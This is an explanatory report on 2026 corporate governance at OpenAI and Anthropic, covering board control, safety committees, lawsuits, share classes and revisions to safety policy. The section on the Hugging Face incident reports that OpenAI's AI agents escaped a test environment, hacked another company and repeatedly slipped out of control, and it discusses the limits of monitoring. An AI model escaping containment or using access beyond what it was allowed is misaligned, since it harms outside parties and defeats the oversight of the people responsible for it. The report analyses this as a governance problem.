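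### Two bankers and a safety researcher

In July 2026 David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the company. On 9 September Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and once led OpenAI's research on it.

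The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this requirement with almost seven weeks left, though the coalition complained that it acted "at the last minute" and suspected it was responding to bad publicity. The choice of Christiano went beyond the requirement, which did not call for safety expertise. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, Stokel-Walker reported, so he can hear how its directors discuss a risk before it reaches the Foundation.

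But his vote will rarely decide anything. The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. If replacing a company director takes a simple majority, Christiano and SSC chair Zico Kolter would need four of those nine to vote against a fellow company director. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreements were stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

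### What Musk's trial settled

Elon Musk's lawsuit ended in May 2026 without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, because the jury found that he had sued too late.

Legal claims have deadlines, which often run from when the plaintiff knew, or should have known, about the conduct. Musk first sued in 2024, five years after OpenAI set up its capped-profit company. A court dismisses a late claim whether or not the accusation is true, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. It also probably does not prevent the attorneys general from raising the same question, since they were not parties to the case. Their decision not to oppose the restructuring would be a bigger obstacle, though California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had made his decision conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him.

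The trial did force OpenAI to disclose documents and its leaders to testify under oath. Much of what the public knows about the SSC comes from Kolter's testimony there. The coalition also used the court record to compile a list of business dealings between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders have an interest:

| Company | Interest | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, a chipmaker | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo own equity | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the 2025 agreements |
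| Helion, a fusion power company | Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion | Talks about buying power |
| Sierra, which makes customer-service chatbots | Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, is its chief executive | Sierra is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners" |

The coalition wrote that Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total, and it called the pattern self-dealing. That goes too far, because the holdings alone do not show that OpenAI paid too much or that anyone with a stake voted on a deal. Boards often handle such conflicts by having the interested director leave the room. A director with a personal interest in a contract would also lose the safe harbour for that decision under Delaware's public benefit corporation law.

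Still, these interests matter for safety because a director who owns part of a chipmaker gains when OpenAI trains more and larger models. OpenAI nevertheless counts D'Angelo as independent. According to the coalition, the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation into Altman's dealings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share sales, to examine them.

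### The mission statement and the safety teams

OpenAI removed explicit references to safety from the nonprofit's mission statement during the restructuring, and the coalition took this as a sign of OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI had already used the remaining wording, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, in its 2018 Charter, and Not For Private Gain had treated it as the nonprofit's legal purpose in April 2025.

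But the mission's wording matters more than it used to, because the company's directors must now consider only the mission when they decide safety issues. An attorney general could easily persuade a judge that benefiting humanity includes keeping it safe. It would be harder to show that a particular release broke the rule, since a director could answer that people would benefit from having the model sooner. If the mission had mentioned safety explicitly, that answer would have been less convincing.

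The coalition also wrote that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. By the coalition's own account, the closures were spread over roughly two years. OpenAI closed two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the agreements existed. The other two were Mission Alignment and Preparedness. The Preparedness team worked on the kind of severe risks covered by the framework OpenAI uses to decide on releases, and according to the coalition, OpenAI dissolved it just before the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face. OpenAI may have moved the team's work elsewhere in the company. The agreements do not require OpenAI to keep any particular team. The SSC could perhaps have used its approval right over safety matters to keep the Preparedness team, but the agreements do not define safety, so OpenAI could also have treated the closure as ordinary staffing.

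OpenAI has since given outside evaluators a larger role. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, dispute resolution and publication. If the evaluators can report freely to the SSC, their assessments could give it information that does not depend on executives.

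### The SSC before and after the Hugging Face incident

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company.

Before then, the best evidence that the SSC had done anything was Kolter's testimony about the delays it had caused. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Fortune (2026) reported.

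The July incident exposed a gap in this kind of oversight, because the models caused harm during testing. The SSC's clearest power is to halt a release, which cannot prevent harm that a model causes before then. Its broader power to require safety measures probably covers testing too. For example, it could have told OpenAI not to run certain tests on computers with any route to the internet.

However, the SSC could have used that power in time only if it had known about the problem. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI for weeks ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Kolter has a right to the safety information that the company's directors receive, but the directors could not have passed on what nobody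 at the company had noticed. A committee that reviews reports from staff has this weakness however strong its legal powers. It could reduce the risk by setting its own monitoring requirements and having someone else check that they are met.

OpenAI has told the public a fair amount about its response. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that by November it was monitoring models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use involving tools. OpenAI had concluded that isolated test environments alone could not contain highly capable models. In September it disclosed further incidents, and it asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI law with shutdown controls and independent audits. The coalition replied that OpenAI's own reforms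 were still voluntary.

Little is publicly known about the SSC's part in this. The committee may have ordered the pause and set the conditions for ending it, or executives may have made those decisions and told the committee afterwards. The difference matters because executives can reverse a safeguard they chose themselves, but should need the SSC's consent to drop one it formally required. Aprill pointed out that companies like OpenAI are "not required to make very much public". The lack of public information is therefore only weak evidence that the committee did nothing, but the public also can't assume that it did much.

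The coalition suggested that the Foundation had neglected a duty to staff the SSC properly. But the Foundation could leave the committee thinly staffed and still comply with the memorandum with California.

### California investigates and sues

In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta about the overlapping boards and asked him to review, before any stock market listing, whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments and had enough independent oversight. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a member of the coalition, said in a press release from the Economic Security Project that Bonta "needs to step in and revisit his agreement with OpenAI". Bracy and Orson Aguilar later reported that Bonta's office, in response to a public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

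The Hugging Face incident gave California attorney general Rob Bonta something more specific to investigate. By early September he had opened a formal investigation into it and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a POLITICO report. At the end of September he served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Fifteen other states also demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

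On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. He alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety. The complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accused OpenAI of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from risky practices.

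OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws apply to ordinary businesses, so he could have sued an AI company with no nonprofit, SSC or special agreement much the same way. One practical reason to use them is that unfair-competition law provides for civil penalties, which the 2025 memorandum does not. Another is that he can argue that OpenAI endangered the public without having to prove why a committee of experts made a particular decision. He also kept his rights under the memorandum.

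If OpenAI withheld as much as Bonta alleges in the suit, the regular meetings he negotiated in the agreements did not give him the information he needed, and he had to use powers he had before the agreements. He is also asking a judge for some measures, such as better safeguards during testing, that the SSC could require without going to court. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office objected to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". The nonprofit was put in control to protect people outside the company from such costs, but the state had to sue it along with the company.

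### The largest charity in America

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held OpenAI equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times story that attributes the $167 billion total to a new tax filing. The Foundation now has more assets than Harvard or the Gates Foundation.

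The filing values the warrant, whose size OpenAI had kept secret, at roughly a fifth of the value of the equity. That figure helps a little in judging whether the nonprofit got a fair exchange for its old claim on profits above the caps. But the estimate depends on assumptions about OpenAI's future share price, so critics would need those assumptions and the number of shares to check the exchange properly.

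The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at year-end. That comparison is harsh, since the restructuring closed only in late October and the Foundation could not easily have sold shares in an unlisted company by December. In the eight months before December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out hundreds of millions, according to a Chinese news report by IT之家, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

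Even large grants would not show that the Foundation controls the company. Under OpenAI's abandoned 2024 plan, the nonprofit would also have funded charitable work, but it would not have chosen the company's directors. The Foundation's wealth may make it more reluctant to use its control. If an SSC order to delay a model reduced OpenAI's share price by 10%, the Foundation's stake would lose about $14 billion in value, fourteen times the grants it approved in those eight months. Its directors could not keep that money and must put the mission first, but they might sincerely believe that $14 billion for medical research would do more good than a few months of extra testing.

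### The planned listing

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of $852 billion. A confidential filing lets a company send the SEC a draft prospectus and revise it before investors can read it. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days of the filing, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI's treatment of users, and New York had demanded records on advertising, children, health data and internal policies. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and was cooperating.

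Bracy and Aguilar asked the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI explained the risks of its structure. They said that no charity had ever taken public a company it controlled. Buyers of the shares would own part of a business whose controlling charity must put its mission above the share price. They also worried about an SEC proposal to require less disclosure in the largest offerings.

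Nonprofit control can be a financial risk to shareholders even if, as the coalition complains, it is too weak to protect the mission. Even if the Foundation seldom overrules the company, investors have to consider that it might do so later, after a serious accident, a change of directors or a court order. The risk is greater if an attorney general may one day insist that the Foundation use its power.

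A stock market listing could help outsiders judge the agreements. OpenAI would probably have to explain how the SSC's approval right works as part of describing its risks, and it might have to publish its contract with the Foundation. It would also have to disclose to investors any significant dealings with companies that its directors partly own. A listing would make it much easier for stockholders, including those who think the company is too cautious, to sue over the balancing duty.

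A public listing would also give the directors a daily share price to watch. If the SSC held back an important model, investors could sell within minutes of the news, and employees with shares would see what the decision had cost them. The mission-only rule for safety decisions would still apply, and the Foundation would keep its right to choose the board.

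## Anthropic's trust and share classes

Anthropic went public before OpenAI. It priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion shares, which comes to $93.5 billion. They got a share of any profits but almost no say in who runs the company, because a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the directors, and the seven co-founders control nearly every other stockholder vote.

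OpenAI's controlling body is a charity, so attorneys general supervise it. Anthropic had no charity to put in charge, so it set up its controls through its charter and private contracts. It did not publish the most important contract until October 2026.

### The design of 2023

Under its charter, Anthropic's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. That purpose includes both building AI and being careful with it, so directors could cite it to justify releasing a model or holding it back.

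The founders also wanted some directors to answer to someone other than investors. The documents for Anthropic's 2021 Series A funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Before then, Anthropic reworked the idea with lawyers and law professors, who looked for ways to get around the arrangement. Anthropic announced the resulting Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. It called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to present it as an example for others.

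Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a type that Delaware law allows. Unlike an ordinary trust, it does not hold property for particular people who can sue if the trustees mismanage it. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the same three interests that directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh. The trustees do not have to put safety first, whereas OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety issues.

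The trust has five voting trustees, and its rules are meant to keep them from having any financial interest in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The lawyers who drafted the trust for Anthropic, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, compared this to how hospital boards renew themselves. They added that the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views.

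The trust's power comes from a class of shares called Class T. At first these shares elected one of five directors, and the number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. One milestone depended on the board finding that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by a researcher who got the charter from the State of Delaware. The trust was to elect a majority within four years regardless of fundraising. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that outside checks matter more as its effects on society grow.

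Class T also entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Notice alone doesn't let the trust block a transaction, but it gives the trustees time to press their directors to stop it.

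### Five classes of stock

Anthropic reorganised its stock for its IPO. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of the new structure. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) identifies the rule that takes voting stock away from employees who join a competitor.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights | When it ends |
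|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Full | No expiry |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | When the holder joins a rival |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None | After fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
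| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A | Becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the board | None | No expiry |

Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders usually hold shares with ten or twenty votes each, so they lose votes as they sell or give shares away. Class F instead carries 50.1% of general votes no matter how many shares the company issues or how few the founders keep. A founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the co-founders vote.

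Each co-founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to donate 80% of their equity. With ordinary shares, donating the equity would also have meant donating the votes. Even when votes are donated, a co-founder may still control some of them. Rijo found two contracts that permanently give Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the right to vote shares owned by two charities.

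The founders argue that this arrangement protects the mission from the stock market. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the prospectus calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors who dislike a delayed release can sell their shares, but they cannot vote in directors who promise to move faster. The founders are not limited in this way, so if they decide to move faster, the trust is the main check on them.

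### How the board gets elected

Anthropic's board now has seven seats. The trust fills four of them, and the general vote fills the other three, as Stokel-Walker reported.

If every Class A holder outside the founding group voted to replace the three directors in the general seats, Class F holders could still keep them in place, because Class F alone has 50.1% of the vote. The founders also own Class A shares. Together they hold about 1.7 billion of the roughly 17 billion shares that Lichtenberg's figures imply, which probably gives them more than 55% of the vote. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The trust names its four directors without input from investors.

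Public investors could decide an election if the founders could not agree on how to vote. A majority of the remaining founders, or four if all seven remain, must agree to cast the Class F vote. Without a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so a 60 to 40 split in Class A would make the whole vote 60 to 40.

The same rule concentrates power as founders leave. If only three founders remained, any two of them could cast 50.1% of the vote. If one of those three then left and nobody returned within 90 days, Class F would disappear and Class A holders would elect the three general directors. By then the board would have split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor would need several annual elections to replace every director. KSL noted that large American companies have mostly abandoned staggered boards because they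 make directors less responsive to shareholders.

Investors also lost a board seat in the listing. Before then, holders of voting preferred stock elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi, and common stockholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. The founders' general vote now decides all three seats.

The trust has a majority of four seats out of seven, but Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that the charter attaches additional approval requirements to one of the four. If the trust could not meet them, it would fill only three seats, the same number as the founders.

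Vacancies have already had that effect. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four board seats, resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and loops found that the trust had not replaced him by early October. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined only in April, so the trust's appointees filled all four seats for only a few weeks. Kreps's resignation left three trust appointees and three other directors. Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Although the trust was entitled to a majority of the board, for more than four months Amodei could therefore have decided any vote in which its directors opposed the rest.

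The trust could have ended this by appointing someone. Suitable candidates may be hard to find, since many people who understand the industry work for or invest in Anthropic's competitors or customers. Still, choosing directors is the trust's main power, so leaving a seat empty for months is a serious lapse, especially in the run-up to a listing.

### Overruling the trust

Anthropic never meant the trust to be permanent in every detail. The 2023 rules allowed three ways to make major changes to it:

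- the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change;
- the trustees and the directors could agree on one, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority;
- a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees.

Anthropic called the last route a "failsafe". The drafters defended it as protecting stockholders from trustees who misused their power. Such a check had obvious appeal because the trust was untested and had no beneficiaries to hold it to account. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power.

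Critics saw the failsafe as a weakness in the structure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority, so the objection was hard to answer.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a clause from an earlier version of the charter that let stockholders change the trust's rights under the charter without its consent in either of two ways. The first required the approval of holders of 85% of the general voting power, excluding the trust's own stock. The second required the approval of a set proportion of the founders' voting stock, half of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Opponents with just over 15% of the votes could have blocked the first route, and later investors with just over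 a quarter of their preferred stock could have blocked the second. The analysis calls Anthropic's public account "odd and misleading" if it describes this clause, but says it might instead describe the separate trust agreement.

According to loops, the charter no longer had such a clause by September 2026. The trust's stock could become ordinary stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several other classes consented. From this, loops concluded that any way of overruling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

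Suppose that after the listing, the founders want to take away the trust's power to elect directors. They could ask the trustees to agree, which is how the company has always expected most changes to happen. If the trustees refuse, the founders could try to amend the charter, but their 50.1% would not be enough by itself. Delaware law requires the board to propose an amendment first, and the trust's four directors could vote it down. The law also generally gives a class of stock its own vote on a change that would weaken its rights, and the trust holds the only Class T share.

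The founders may be able to overrule the trust if employees vote with them. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concluded that they can, but he gave no percentages. The employees' Class E stock exists for votes of this kind. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes it as carrying a vote on specified protections.

Whether employees would obstruct an attempt to weaken the trust depends on the dispute. If the founders wanted to weaken it to please investors, many employees who joined Anthropic for its mission might vote no, and they would lose nothing directly. But if the trust's directors had just dismissed a popular chief executive, the employees would be the most likely to side with him. OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could help vote the trust out of power without making any threat.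 Many of them also own shares whose price would fall in a fight over control.

The founders would find it harder to drop PBC status with their votes alone. They control the majority of voting stock needed to approve the change, but the trust's directors could refuse to propose it if there are four of them.

Anthropic has also planned for losing the trust. KSL reported that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions even if someone with no commitment to the company's mission obtained the Class T share. The new holder could, however, choose the people who carry out that duty.

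### Who decides whether to release a model

The trust does not normally approve releases. Popular AI found that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, and the trust's influence comes mostly from choosing directors and giving advice. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. With one exception, this overstates its powers.

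According to Sharma, the prospectus describes how Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict who can use it or keep it from general use. But law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board the final decision.

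Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages severe risks. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan for developing or releasing a model can go ahead. The board can presumably overrule them, since it has final authority over management.

The exception is when Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already poses similar dangers, so its own system would add relatively little risk. In that case, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, which sets out the company's assessment.

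Requiring outside consent here is sensible, because developers in a race can easily point to their rivals' behaviour as a justification, and almost all of them can do so at once. But the trust gets a vote only if someone decides that a report relies "heavily" on this argument, and the people who write the report have an interest in finding other grounds. Sharma asked who would make sure that the company obtained the required approvals before going ahead. The rule also lacks the charter's protection because it is part of a company policy, which Anthropic has revised before.

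Apart from this rule, the trust has less direct power over a release than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can order a model held back. Suppose Anthropic's chief executive approves a model after ambiguous tests, without relying on what rivals have done. The trustees could tell their directors they object, and those directors could call a board meeting and vote to stop the release. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but customers might have been using the model for weeks by the time the new directors had read the test results. The threat of replacement could still influence directors beforehand if they believe the trustees would carry it out.

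The trustees would also have to find out about the problem in time. They can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or when the effort would be clearly unreasonable and far out of proportion to the benefit. But the right to request information helps most when trustees already suspect something, and an ordinary release is not clearly among the actions that require advance notice.

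The trustees' best source of information may be the board's safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Both held trust seats, so they depended on the trustees for their jobs. Neither made his career in AI, and like the part-time members of OpenAI's SSC, they must rely heavily on what staff tell them.

Sharma suggested that before any AI company approves a launch, its finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could survive such a delay. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the offering, and the company's own share of the proceeds added about $92 billion before expenses. But it has committed to spending far more than that. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so a long delay could cost Anthropic investment as well as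 sales. Because Anthropic has not disclosed the targets, outsiders cannot tell how long a delay would have to last before Google could withhold money.

### Who the trustees are

Frazier called the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also thought the founders' role in picking the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about how independent the trustees are.

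The first trustees had some claim to independence and expertise. They included Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. By October 2026, only one of the original five remained, the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. He is therefore the only current trustee the company chose directly. The company could still have indirect influence, because each group of trustees picks the next and must hear the chief executive's views on candidates first.

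The other trustees Lichtenberg listed that month were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust, but Lichtenberg did not list him. Stubbs joined days before the company filed its prospectus. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the planned listing would put increasing pressure on the trust's unusual role.

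The four trustees are accomplished and probably do not need Anthropic's approval. But Mowshowitz wrote that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership supports his view. None of the four is known mainly for work on how AI systems fail, as Christiano is, though Stubbs has advised the government on national security science and could presumably follow a technical argument. The trustees' main task is to choose directors, and a sound judge of people may do that better than a specialist. They would need more technical knowledge to approve a Risk Report or to recognise that management had left something out of one.

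One-year terms let the trustees drop a colleague who neglects the work, and the drafters intended them to bring frequent review. But a trustee who makes trouble has to win over the others every year to keep the seat. The fast turnover also leaves the group with little shared experience of the company. When Anthropic listed, two of the four trustees had served for less than six months.

The listing gave the founders another way to influence the choice of directors. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules, including the requirement that its nominations and governance committee be independent. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The committee cannot override the trust's choice of its four directors, but it can influence which candidates and what information the rest of the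 board sees.

### What Anthropic published, and who can enforce it

For three years Anthropic asked the public to trust an arrangement whose terms it kept mostly private. In early October 2026, loops was still urging it to publish the trust agreement and a separate Voting Agreement, which might have bound the trust to choose directors in certain ways. Anthropic published the trust agreement on 26 October as one of 33 exhibits to its prospectus. According to Rijo's inventory, the exhibits also include:

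- five charter and bylaw documents;
- the agreement among the founders;
- an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement;
- the two contracts on the charities' votes;
- financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, a chipmaker.

The inventory does not list the Voting Agreement under that name. Such agreements usually end when a company lists its shares, so it may no longer matter, but outsiders cannot check whether it influenced the trust's earlier appointments without seeing it. Anthropic also redacted large parts of the commercial contracts. The disclosure is still a large improvement, because critics who once had to guess whether stockholders could overrule the trust can now cite the documents, and Anthropic would find it much harder to change them unnoticed. Securities law also makes it risky for the company to mislead investors about the arrangement.

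The trust agreement became public only because of a stock offering. The public needed it just as much in 2023, when Anthropic was already citing the trust as a reason for confidence in the company.

Few people can enforce the trust's terms, even though the terms are now public. Sharma found that a stockholder or group can sue only after holding at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year, and must keep that much until the case ends. The calculation excludes Class F and the trustees' shares. Even if only half of Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares counted, 10% of that half would cost about $70 billion at the offering price. By contrast, a suit over the board's balancing duty now requires only $2 million of stock.

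The trustees, the company and the founders' company that holds Class F can also enforce the trust agreement. The agreement gives attorneys general no role like the one they have in supervising the OpenAI Foundation. If the trustees neglected their duties, the founders and managers whom the trust is supposed to keep in check would therefore be best placed to sue them.

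## Anthropic's decisions when its mission was costly

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its safety policy that removed an earlier commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The same day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, who wanted the company to drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal work.

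Delaware law required neither promise. If Anthropic's legal form makes it behave differently from an ordinary company, outsiders should be able to see the difference in decisions like these.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched levels of AI capability with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records later changes to the policy.

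| Version | What Anthropic promised about pausing |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause training if its models outran its safety procedures |
| October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, judged by more flexible tests |
| February 2026 | To delay only in situations that depend on what competitors are doing |
| April 2026 | The same, adding that it may consider pausing in other cases |

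Anthropic had loosened smaller rules before the 2026 rewrite. In 2024 it allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one, and two months later it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to withstand. Some of these changes were sensible. For example, Anthropic had found that the three-month schedule made teams test more often but less well. In 2024 it also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

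The February 2026 rewrite was a much bigger change. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

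### When Anthropic would delay now

Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. It then waits until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic then waits until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

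A model qualifies as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that AI tools that merely kept progress from slowing would not count.

Suppose Anthropic and two other companies are about to build such models, Anthropic has no clear lead, and one of the others is careless. Neither promise would apply, yet in a race like this the public would have the most reason to want someone to stop.

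Models that fall short of the bar can still be dangerous. One row of the policy covers AI that would let a well-funded team develop new biological weapons without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect such models well enough to defeat even well-resourced attackers, but it has declined to promise that it will do all of this alone. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use.

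Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises do not cover. This gives outsiders some evidence of its intentions, but the policy is voluntary and the company decides whether to follow through.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed this procedure in February, the directors approved the rewrite, and the trustees could object to it but not block it. The changelog does not record either group's views.

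Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Mowshowitz thought a Wall Street Journal headline about Anthropic dialling back its commitments left a lot out but was not wrong.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and publicly grades itself against a list of safety goals. It also points out that it always meant the policy to be a living document. This is a fair answer to the charge of bad faith, but it does not restore the value of the old promise. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic cited competition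 as its reason for withdrawing the promise. The public can learn from the reports how much risk the company is taking, but cannot use them to force the company to take less.

An ordinary company might never have made the promise, but if it had, it would probably have dropped it too. PBC status made no obvious difference, because the balancing duty would have allowed the directors to keep the promise or abandon it. The trust only had the right to give its opinion.

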